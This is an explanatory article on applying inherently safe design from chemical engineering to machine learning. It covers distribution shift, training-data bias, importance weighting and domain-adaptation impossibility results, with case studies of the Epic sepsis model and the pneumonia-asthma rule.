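# Inherently safe design of machine learning systems under distribution shift and training-data bias

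## What inherently safe design means for a learned model

In safety engineering, inherently safe design removes a hazard from a system instead of controlling it. Chemical engineers named the idea in the late 1970s. Since 2016 some researchers have tried to apply it to machine learning, where a program learns from past examples to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Such a model can do well on those examples and fail, sometimes dangerously, on later cases. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, proposed that designers remove part of that danger by requiring models that people can understand and by leaving out features that do not help cause the outcome.

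### Hazard, harm, risk and uncertainty

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that learn and act in the physical world, defines a hazard as a condition that may cause harm. A tank of chlorine is a hazard even when it isn't leaking. Varshney and Alemzadeh define harm as an undesired outcome whose consequences for people exceed some threshold of severity, so a wrong prison sentence counts as harm but a dull story at the top of a news page does not.

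Risk is the expected cost of harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost weighted by its probability. Calculating it requires knowing the probabilities, and Hansson (2006) notes in *Safe Design* that people rarely do outside textbook cases such as dice and roulette wheels. A roulette player faces risk, while someone choosing between two dinner parties faces uncertainty because the probabilities of how the evenings will go are unknown. Uncertainty is epistemic when the probabilities are unknown because of missing knowledge, which could be gathered in principle, but often not in practice. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention the view of some decision theorists that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty, but still distinguish risk from epistemic uncertainty.

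Hansson argues for keeping them apart with the example of a ship. A builder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and an analyst calculates that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still fit the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and it is hard to see how a calculation could account for its own errors.

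*A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* reports that IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risks. Varshney and Alemzadeh use a broader definition from the philosophy of engineering, in which safety means reducing both the risk of harmful outcomes and the epistemic uncertainty about them. Most of their later claims about machine learning depend on including epistemic uncertainty in the definition.

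### Avoiding hazards, and three other strategies

In June 1974 a temporary bypass pipe between two reactors failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. According to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. The main cause was poor engineering of the pipe, but Murphy and Ackroyd add in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held a smaller amount of flammable liquid or had kept it below its boiling point.

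Trevor Kletz, an engineer at the chemical company ICI, turned that observation into a method. In a 2012 primer for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Dennis Hendershot traces the method to a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Engineers had usually accepted the hazardous material and surrounded it with interlocks, procedures and emergency plans. Kletz first asked whether the plant needed so much of the material, or any at all.

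The 1984 leak at Bhopal, which killed more than 2,000 people, shows how important the question can be. The toxic chemical, methyl isocyanate, was an intermediate, not a raw material or a product of the plant. NEI Magazine points out that the operators could have used it as they made it, with a few kilogrammes in a pipeline instead of 100 tonnes in a tank. The plant's protective equipment was out of order.

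Avoidance is one strategy among several. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four groups, and Varshney and Alemzadeh looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning:

| Strategy | What it does | Physical example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Removes the hazard | An airship that contains no hydrogen | Readable models; causal features only |
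| Safety reserves | Leave a margin for conditions worse than expected | A bridge that can bear twice its greatest expected load | Training against the worst plausible conditions |
| Safe fail | Keeps the system safe when its main function fails | A handle that stops the train if the driver falls asleep | A model that declines to predict and passes the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Add measures outside the core design | Posted warnings and operator training | Software that warns its users; open data that outsiders can audit |

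Hansson describes inherently safe design as the recommended first step. Using fireproof material is better than keeping flammable material at a low temperature, because the flammable material is safe only while somebody keeps it cool.

### What a learning algorithm minimises

To see where a hazard could enter a learned model, it helps to know what the training procedure aims at. Each case has features, written $X$, which are the recorded facts about it (a patient's age and blood pressure, say), and an outcome, written $Y$. A model $h$ is a function from features to a predicted outcome. A loss function $L$ puts a number on how bad a prediction is, given what actually happened. The quantity a designer would like to make small is the expected loss over all the cases the model could meet:

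$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has the joint distribution of features and outcomes. What the designer has is a training sample of $m$ past cases, $(x_1, y_1)$ to $(x_m, y_m)$. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on that sample:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, this average is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong. A law of large numbers justifies the method. When the sample comes from the same distribution as future cases, and the family of candidate models is not too rich for the sample size, the sample average is close to the true expectation for every model in the family. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the argument, grants that the method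 has been very successful and that it deals with risk. He objects that it does not deal with epistemic uncertainty, which arises in at least three ways.

The training data may come from a different distribution than the deployment data. Statisticians can correct for some differences if they know what they are, but often they do not. Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered a version of this problem at IBM, in a project to predict which employees would resign within six months. The training sample labelled everyone still on the payroll as staying, but some of them were about to leave. Minimising the average loss on that sample, however carefully, would not have revealed the wrong labels.

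A sample from the right distribution can still have regions with no data. One possible case in the IBM data was an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled no one else in the records. A model will still make a prediction for such a person, using its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the model family about how to extend a pattern beyond the data. The sample contains nothing to test those assumptions. Errors on rare cases also have little effect on average accuracy. If a model is always wrong about a kind of case that occurs once in a thousand, its overall accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point.

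Expected loss is an average over an unlimited number of predictions, but a hospital may use a model on only a handful of patients. If a model with a true error rate of 2% is applied to ten people, the chance of at least one error is about 18%, and one error in ten is five times the rate the hospital relied on. This would be true even of the best possible model.

A separate difficulty is that the loss function usually measures the distance between prediction and truth, not the harm an error does to people. Expected loss therefore equals the engineer's risk only if someone has included that harm in $L$. Varshney and Alemzadeh illustrate this with loans for solar panels in rural India. The lender wants approval for those who will repay, which fits the usual loss function. The applicant wants approval regardless, and society also wants the decisions to be fair between religions and castes.

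### The argument in five premises

Varshney and Alemzadeh do not number their premises, but the case for inherently safe design divides naturally into five.

1. Training data may contain biases that the user does not know about and that will be absent in deployment, or patterns that would be harmful to act on.
2. Boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it) and deep neural networks may exploit these biases and patterns to reach high accuracy.
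3. Such models are so complex that it is very difficult to foresee how they will react to a shift in the data, or whether harm will follow.
4. When people can read a model, they can find the parts that capture quirks of the data and take them out. When designers admit only causal features, those that influence the outcome, they keep out phenomena that play no part in producing it.
5. These restrictions may cost accuracy on data that resemble the training data, but the reduction in epistemic uncertainty and in unwanted bias can be worth the loss.

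The first premise combines two different problems. Some patterns will stop holding, while others may continue to hold but no one should use them. The applicant's surname in the solar loan data was of the second kind. It strongly indicated religion and caste, and using it raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair. Testing a model on fresh data might expose the first problem, but it would make the second look like a success because the surname would still improve accuracy.

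Premise 3 is about whether people can foresee what will break a complex model, not how often it breaks. The premise could be true even if a deep network held up better than a short list of rules under most shifts, provided that nobody could say beforehand which shifts would break the network. Benchmarks of average robustness are therefore only indirectly relevant to premise 3, and much more relevant to premise 5.

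Premise 4 excludes the popular approach of using a tool to explain a complex model after training. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count this as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the decision rule that the model uses. A reviewer who approves the explanation has approved a description that may not match how the model makes decisions.

The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters for the last premise. Suppose an unrestricted model errs on 5% of cases when deployment matches training and on 30% when it does not, while a readable model errs on 7% and 10%. The unrestricted model has the lower expected error if the chance of a mismatch is below about 9%. A designer who knew that chance could choose by expected error, but one who doesn't might reasonably prefer the readable model because its error rate varies less. Hansson defends this sort of preference on the grounds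 that choosing the less uncertain option keeps the risk within stricter bounds. But the example works only because it assumes that the readable model degrades less. Whether real readable models do is an empirical question, and Varshney and Alemzadeh report no experiment that compares the two kinds.

They do offer the IBM project as evidence. The team insisted on a readable model and used C5.0, a program that turns decision trees into sets of if-then rules. When they read the rules, they found that several predictive features reflected a contract clause requiring employees who had joined through the acquisition of their company to stay for a fixed period. That pattern would not persist. The case is good support for premise 1 and the first half of premise 4, but it doesn't support premise 2, because the readable model had learned the temporary pattern too. It is also a single case, reported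 by people who favour the method.

Varshney applies the argument to uses such as medical diagnosis and sentencing, where errors are serious and data are often scarce. For uses such as choosing news stories or compressing video, where errors do little harm and there are billions of data points, he thinks minimising average loss is enough.

### What there is to exclude when the hazard is a rule

The airship is a slightly misleading model. Hydrogen is flammable wherever it is, so it fits the AIChE primer's definition of a hazard as an inherent physical or chemical characteristic with the potential to cause harm. The rule about acquired employees has no such characteristic. It described the past correctly, and it becomes dangerous only when someone applies it to a workforce for which it no longer holds. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) suits this case better because it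 defines hazards as states of a whole system that precede a loss, and it counts the people and organisations around the software as part of the system. It concludes that safety is not a property of a component, since accidents happen even when every component meets its specification. On that view no model is inherently safe by itself, and a designer can at most keep out of the model something that would otherwise contribute to a hazardous state.

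One option is to delete individual rules from the model, as the IBM team did, but someone first has to recognise a rule as spurious. Airship designers knew that hydrogen burns, whereas premise 1 concerns biases "unknown to the user". Reading a model is therefore a search for hazards, and deletion removes only those the reader notices. This closely resembles an audit, which is a procedural safeguard. Hendershot remarks that it hardly matters whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is called inherent or passive protection. The classification matters somewhat more for learned models, because inherently safe design comes first on the list for not depending on anyone's vigilance, and deleting rules depends on an attentive reader.

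Dropping a feature seems closer to leaving the hydrogen out of an airship, but it may not remove the hazard. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's loan example, removing the surname would not have ensured fair decisions, because other features may be correlated with it and carry the same information. They instead added a margin on the accuracy for each group, which is a safety reserve and so controls the hazard rather than excluding it.

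The closest analogue to Kletz's idea is probably to restrict the family of models before training begins. If the family contains only short lists of rules, no training sample can produce a rule too complicated to read. This permanently excludes the opacity in premise 3, but still allows short rules that are false.

Two cautions from chemical engineering also apply to learned models. Hendershot writes that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to a named hazard, and that a change which reduces one hazard may increase another or introduce a new one. Likewise, a model with fewer features may be free of a spurious rule but miss more sick patients. Hendershot also observes that the hazardous property is sometimes the useful one, as with petrol, which is useful as a fuel because it burns. Spurious rules are often useful too. They survive training because they predict well, so removing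 them reduces accuracy on the data at hand. Kletz asked designers to make a low stock of hazardous material one of their aims, but he never proposed banning plants with large stocks, and he expected that alternatives would often prove impossible.

Early attempts to apply the scheme to self-driving cars confirmed that expectation. Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving system with an inherently safe design. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) adopted the four strategies but set aside the first, inherently safe design, in favour of error detection and robustness. They judged the field "far from reaching" inherently safe AI because nobody could fully specify a deep network, trace its design or verify its behaviour.

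Later writers have revised both that view and the meaning of the term. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, still called the problem open, but they defined an inherently safe model as one that is, or can be verified to be, free of errors in its intended domain. This is a far stricter standard than Varshney and Alemzadeh's, which allows a model many mistakes as long as people can interpret it and its features are causal. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) broadens the term to include defences against deliberately distorted inputs and the alignment of a system with human values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that large deployed systems still rely on dense networks with no built-in interpretability.

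The pessimism of 2020, however, concerned networks that process camera images. According to the same survey of autonomous driving, simple linear models that use a few sensor readings do not pose the verification problem that deep networks do. A rule set built on personnel records is much closer to those linear models than to a car's vision system.

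## How training data can differ from the cases a model meets

The case for inherently safe design starts from the premise that patterns in the training data may be missing or different when people use the model. The harm depends on what has changed. Designers can correct some differences with simple arithmetic, but they can't detect others until they observe new outcomes.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

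Distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution of features and outcomes in training, $P(X, Y)$, and the one in deployment, $Q(X, Y)$. Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

The first factoring separates how common each kind of case is from how often the outcome occurs among cases of that kind. The second separates how common the outcome is from what cases with that outcome look like.

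In covariate shift, the input distribution $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. A hospital that opens a geriatric ward will see more 80-year-olds, but an 80-year-old with a given set of test results is as likely to be ill as before.

In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. Flu causes the same symptoms during an epidemic as at other times, but more people have it. If 90% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever, the chance that a patient with a fever has flu rises from 32% to 79% when the share of all patients with flu rises from 5% to 30%.

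In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give the example of food stamps in the United States, where each state has its own eligibility rules, so the same household might receive them in one state but not in another. Label shift usually changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too, as the flu example shows, but the predictions are easy to correct because the designer needs only the new frequency of the outcome.

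### How one hidden confounder changes everything at once

Real shifts don't have to respect these categories. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that influences both the features and the outcome. Smoking would be one in a model that predicts lung disease from a cough, if nobody recorded who smokes. Imagine that 10% of non-smokers and 50% of smokers have the disease, that 20% of non-smokers and 70% of smokers have a cough, and that within each group the two are unrelated. The only difference between two towns is how many people smoke:

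| Quantity | Town where 20% smoke | Town where 60% smoke |
|---|---|---|
| People with a cough, $P(X)$ | 30% | 50% |
| People with the disease, $P(Y)$ | 18% | 34% |
| Disease among people with a cough, $P(Y \mid X)$ | 29% | 44% |
| Cough among people with the disease, $P(X \mid Y)$ | 48% | 64% |

Every row changes, although nothing about smokers or non-smokers has changed. Strictly speaking, this is neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift, because each requires one of the last two rows to stay the same. Reddy and colleagues use the terms more loosely, for any change in $P(X)$ or $P(Y)$, and in that sense covariate, label and concept shift all occur here.

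If the model had smoking status as a feature, the change would be an ordinary covariate shift. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, prove a similar result for diagnosis from a biomarker such as a heart tracing, where a trait such as high body mass index affects both the disease and the tracing. When the trait becomes more common, the chance of disease given the tracing generally changes, but the chance given both the tracing and the trait does not.

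In a simulation, 40% of patients in the training population had the trait. When that share rose above 80%, a predictor that used only the biomarker did worse than random guessing, while one that used both the biomarker and the trait stayed as accurate as the best possible predictor. The case was deliberately severe: the biomarker rose with disease in one group and fell with it in the other. In a second simulation, where the disease affected the biomarker much more than the trait did, the shift made almost no difference. A hidden confounder can therefore make a model much less accurate, depending on how strongly it distorts the relationship the model relies on.

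### What "bias" means

Training data is biased when it systematically misrepresents the cases the model will meet. The bias doesn't have to involve unfairness. For example, a sample of machine parts mostly from one factory is biased if the model will inspect parts from all the factories.

Social bias is unfair treatment of a group of people. Even a perfectly representative sample can contain it, as with the surnames in the solar loan data. A better sample remedies training-data bias but not social bias of this sort, because the model would only estimate the unfair pattern more precisely.

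Inductive bias, by contrast, comes from the model family, not the data. A linear model, for instance, assumes that each extra year of age adds the same amount to a risk score. Every learning method needs some such assumption to make predictions about cases outside its training data.

### How samples become unrepresentative

The simplest cause is selection. A clinic that sees mild cases may use a model trained on records from a hospital that treats mostly severe ones. If selection depended only on the recorded features $X$, the records still give the right distribution of the outcome $Y$ given those features, $P(Y \mid X)$, and only the distribution of $X$ differs, which is called covariate shift. If selection depended on something unrecorded, $P(Y \mid X)$ may be wrong as well.

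The same distinction matters for selective labels, outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Suppose its officers approved applicants without a credit history only when an interview went well, 90% of those approved repaid, and nobody recorded the interviews. A model trained on the bank's records will predict a 90% repayment rate for applicants without a credit history. If the bank then replaces the officers with the model, it will also lend to people the officers would have turned down, and fewer of them may repay. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because those records also lack outcomes for rejected applicants.

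A decision can also change the outcome itself. For example, a well-known pneumonia model learned from patients whose treatment had already lowered their risk of dying.

Faulty measurement can shift the data even when nothing in the world has changed. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that predicts which customers are about to leave. An error in reading its activity logs makes customers look less active than they are, and a failed overnight job leaves the model with out-of-date figures. The recorded outcome can also be wrong, as it was for some employees in the IBM data.

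The passage of time alone is often enough to make training data differ from the cases a model meets. *Why did the distribution change* gives the example of retailers during COVID-19, whose stock levels probably shifted because demand for certain products was unusually high. A model of ordinary demand would have been out of date within weeks, even if its training sample had been perfect.

Finally, a model can change the data by influencing decisions. In Leest and colleagues' example, one model identifies customers at risk of leaving and another ranks the special offers the company might send them. When the company changes its policy on whom to contact, the second model has to rank offers for a different set of customers, possibly ones not represented in its training data. Its later training data will also come only from customers the company contacted, which is the selective labels problem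 again.

These causes need different remedies. Repairing the data pipeline fixes a parsing error, while retraining the model on the faulty figures would make the problem worse. But Leest and colleagues point out that the usual monitoring tools show only that a distribution has shifted, so engineers often have to trace the cause by hand.

### Correcting for a known change of mix

Consider a model that errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. In a hospital where 80% of patients are younger, its overall error is

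$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 8\%$$

In a hospital where only 20% are younger, it is

$$0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 17\%$$

The error has more than doubled, although the model is as accurate as before on each group.

Importance weighting corrects for this. As *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) explains in a discussion of credit scoring, it gives each training case a weight equal to the ratio of the two densities, $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$, so that the weighted sample has the same mix of features as the target. Younger patients get a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and older patients a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. In a test sample of 1,000 patients from the first hospital, the model makes 40 errors among 800 younger patients and 40 among 200 older ones. The weighted error is

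$$\frac{40 \times 0.25 + 40 \times 4}{1000} = 17\%$$

which is the right figure for the second hospital, found without a single outcome from it. Designers can use the same weights in training. Each error on an older patient then counts 16 times as much as an error on a younger one, and the algorithm will accept more errors on younger patients if that avoids enough errors on older ones.

The correction reduces precision because most of the weight now falls on the 200 older patients. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted patients provide about as much information as 308 unweighted ones.

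It also depends on $P(Y \mid X)$ staying the same. If older patients at the second hospital have more complicated illnesses, and the model errs on 35% of them, the true error is 29%. The weighted estimate is still 17%, because the weights contain no information about outcomes at the second hospital. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard way of splitting such a change. Write $Z_0$ for the expected loss on a case when outcomes follow the old pattern, $Z_1$ for the expected loss when they follow the new one, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ for averages over the old and new mix of cases:

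$$E_1[Z_1] - E_0[Z_0] = \underbrace{E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]}_{\text{change of mix}} + \underbrace{E_1[Z_1 - Z_0]}_{\text{change of outcomes}}$$

Of the 21-point rise, 9 points come from the change in mix (8% to 17%) and 12 from the change in outcomes (17% to 29%). Importance weighting recovers the 9 points, but finding the other 12 requires collecting outcomes at the second hospital.

Weighting also fails where training data are absent or very sparse. If the first hospital had no older patients, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero, and there would be no cases to apply it to. If 2 of its 1,000 patients were older, each would get a weight of 400. The estimated error would be about 1%, 41% or 81%, depending on whether the model was wrong about neither, one or both of them.

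### What the impossibility theorems prove

Researchers call the general problem domain adaptation. The learner has cases with outcomes from the training population, but only features from the new one. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions would guarantee success. They considered three:

- The features have similar distributions in both populations, as far as models in the chosen family can tell them apart.
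- Some model in the family has a low error on both populations.
- The shift is a covariate shift, so $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in both.

Earlier work had shown that the first two assumptions together are enough, even for plain empirical risk minimisation. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. Under covariate shift and only one of the other assumptions, there are populations on which any learning algorithm can fail, however much data it has. For some pattern of outcomes that satisfies the assumptions, the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of producing a model that is wrong on at least half of the new cases.

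Similar features and covariate shift together do not guarantee that a model will do well on new cases. The proof uses closely spaced points numbered along a line. All the training cases fall on odd-numbered points and have outcome 0, while all the new cases fall on even-numbered points. A model that cuts the line at a threshold can hardly separate the two sets, so the features count as similar. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point belongs to both populations. But the even-numbered points might all have outcome 0 or all have outcome 1, and the learner gets the same data either way. Whatever model it chooses, the error rates on the new cases in the two situations add up to 100%, so in one of them the model is wrong at least half the time.

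Outcomes in the real world don't alternate like this between neighbours. A doctor can reasonably assume that patients aged 70 and 71 are much alike, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that adaptation often works in practice. But the doctor's assumption comes from knowledge of patients, not from the sample, and the theorem shows that covariate shift and similar features are not enough without some such assumption. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, later found that even very strong assumptions may not help much. In some settings where adaptation is possible in principle, the number of cases it requires grows without limit as the number of possible feature values grows.

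Another example by Ben-David and colleagues shows a limit of importance weighting. Training cases have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with outcome 0 for scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and outcome 1 for all others. The candidate models predict 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it. The best cutoff for the training data is 0.7, which is wrong only for the 10% of cases above 0.9. Suppose every new case scores above 0.9. Weighting then counts only the training cases in that range, which moves the cutoff to 1. If outcomes there are still 1, this cuts the error on new cases from 100% to zero. If they have changed to 0 (concept shift), it raises the error from zero to 100%. The learner has the same data in both situations, so no test on those data could show whether weighting will help or hurt.

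A popular alternative is to train a deep network to find features whose distribution is the same in both populations. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which a model with such features predicts well on the training population but fails on the new one.

These results hold for every learning algorithm, including one that produces short, readable rules. Readability can therefore help protect a model from shift only by letting a person add knowledge that the sample lacks, such as the fact that a contract clause will soon expire.

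### Which kinds of shift occur in practice

How much the theorems matter depends partly on how common concept shift is. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this for tabular data, the tables of recorded facts that lenders and hospitals typically use. Their test collection, WhyShift, has five datasets built from the US census and traffic records. They trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another, using 22 methods and more than 86,000 configurations.

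To divide each loss of accuracy between its causes, they used a method by Cai and colleagues. One can compare outcomes for the same features only where both populations have cases, so the method weights each sample towards the features the two have in common. It then measures how much accuracy the model loses when only the outcomes change within this shared group. That part counts as concept shift, and the rest counts as covariate shift. For boosted trees the results included:

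| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | Fit between accuracy in the two places ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journeys | New York | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
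| Road accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, with an artificial change of age mix | Mostly younger people | Mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row is close to the hospital example. Liu and colleagues drew 80% of the training cases, but only 20% of the test cases, from younger Californians. They had to construct this shift because strong covariate shift was hard to find in their data. They also examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. They attribute most of the loss to concept shift in 80% of these pairs in one passage and 87.2% in another.

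The four-in-five figure for concept shift applies only to pairs with large losses, not to all shifts. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group and tested them on the smallest in five commonly used datasets, the models transferred fairly well. They suspect that concept shift is common in tabular data because important features are missing, as with smoking in the two towns. They expect less of it in image recognition, where the pixels usually contain most of what a person would need to name the object.

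The last column measures how well a straight line relates accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data, across all the methods and settings. Under the artificial age shift, models that did better on the original data also did better on the shifted data. For road accidents, accuracy in California barely predicted accuracy in Oregon. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a much more regular, linear trend on a different set of tabular tasks, so the relationship doesn't always break down. Still, a designer who doesn't know which kind of shift is coming can't assume that the best model on the original data will remain the best after the shift.

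Later work mostly supports the finding. The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs of populations and 45 methods, and concept shift was still the most common kind. Reddy and colleagues report every kind of shift in all eight real datasets they examined. But their evidence on concept shift is weaker than it looks, because most of their estimates are above the mathematical maximum for a yes-or-no outcome.

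*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) is more encouraging about correcting models by hand. It concludes that updating the model for a small number of features often accounts well for the loss of accuracy in tabular tasks. Liu and colleagues found something similar for income in California and Puerto Rico. Using a shallow decision tree, they found that outcomes differed most among people with college degrees in business and education jobs. But both methods need outcomes from the new population, which a designer doesn't have before deployment.

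### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to warn staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

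Wong and colleagues measured the Epic sepsis model's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Among the patients with sepsis it identified, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts offered new help in about 7% of sepsis cases.

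Part of the gap comes from measuring a different outcome rather than from distribution shift, because Wong and colleagues defined sepsis and its onset differently from Epic. The case also fits premise 2 poorly, because the model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, rather than a deep network or boosted trees. People could in principle have read the model, but it was proprietary, and hospitals adopted it without an independent check of this kind.

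In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic changed the definition of sepsis onset and the features, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. Local training directly addresses differences between hospitals, including concept shift, because it replaces outcomes from elsewhere with outcomes from the hospital that will use the model. It does not address later changes at that hospital or faults in how the hospital records outcomes.

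It also might not fix the problem that Kamran and colleagues (2024) identified in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They tested the earlier version on about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Its AUC was 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and it fell to roughly chance when they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. A model that relied on these signs could score just as well on a hospital's own records, but it would be of little use to a doctor who needed a warning before suspecting anything.

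## How models learn rules that fail or do harm

Epic's sepsis scores partly reflected care that clinicians had already begun. A research project on pneumonia encountered a more dangerous version of this problem in the 1990s. Varshney and Alemzadeh cite a later account of the project when they warn that complex models may learn harmful rules.

### The pneumonia project

Some pneumonia patients need hospital care, while others can safely take antibiotics at home. Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted a model to help doctors tell them apart, which would save money by keeping mild cases out of hospital. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record had 46 features, such as age, blood pressure, other illnesses and X-ray findings.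 About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The team trained its models on the records of 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Cooper and colleagues compared eight models, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules. Overall accuracy mattered little, because a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 89% of the time, so they measured the death rate among the patients each model rated safest. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of the safest 30% or so died. When the groups included between 10% and 60% of patients, the death rates in the eight models' groups differed by at most one percentage point. The team estimated that reliably telling logistic regression apart from another model would take at least 27,000 patients, and usually far more.

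A second dataset covered 2,287 patients from 1991 to 1994, some treated in hospital and some at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used it to predict death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later returned to the first dataset with newer methods. The table gives the AUC of several models from each study:

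| Model | Dire outcomes, second dataset (2005) | Deaths, first dataset (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Rule learner | 0.851 | – |
| Best neural network | 0.863 | – |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | – | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | – | 0.849 |
| Readable additive model with pairs of features | – | 0.858 |

Caruana and colleagues cite a wide gap between neural networks, at 0.86, and logistic regression, at 0.77, which appears to come from the second dataset. That comparison overstates the networks' advantage. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases but dropped to 0.774 with all 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that their method of selecting variables caused the drop. The difference between the rule learner and the best network was so small that it could easily have been due to chance. On the first dataset,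 Caruana and colleagues put the networks' lead over logistic regression at only about 0.02.

The networks were the project's most accurate models and strong candidates for a clinical trial. Then the rule learner produced a rule linking a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The model had no feature for this treatment, so it learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death.

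The explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues don't say how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how many died. Selection may also have contributed. The first dataset contained only patients admitted to hospital, and if doctors admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia than they did other people, that alone would have lowered the death rate among the asthma patients in the records. Age is a less likely explanation, because asthma still lowered the predicted risk in the 2015 model, which took age into account. In both likely explanations, the pattern arises because doctors treated asthma as dangerous.

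Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, but a person could correct its weight on asthma by hand. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. They knew of ways to repair a network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team decided to go ahead only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression.

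Caruana and colleagues found some support for this worry when they reanalysed the first dataset. Their readable model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and they suspect that these patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern, even though they also had readable models.

### Accurate rules that are dangerous to use

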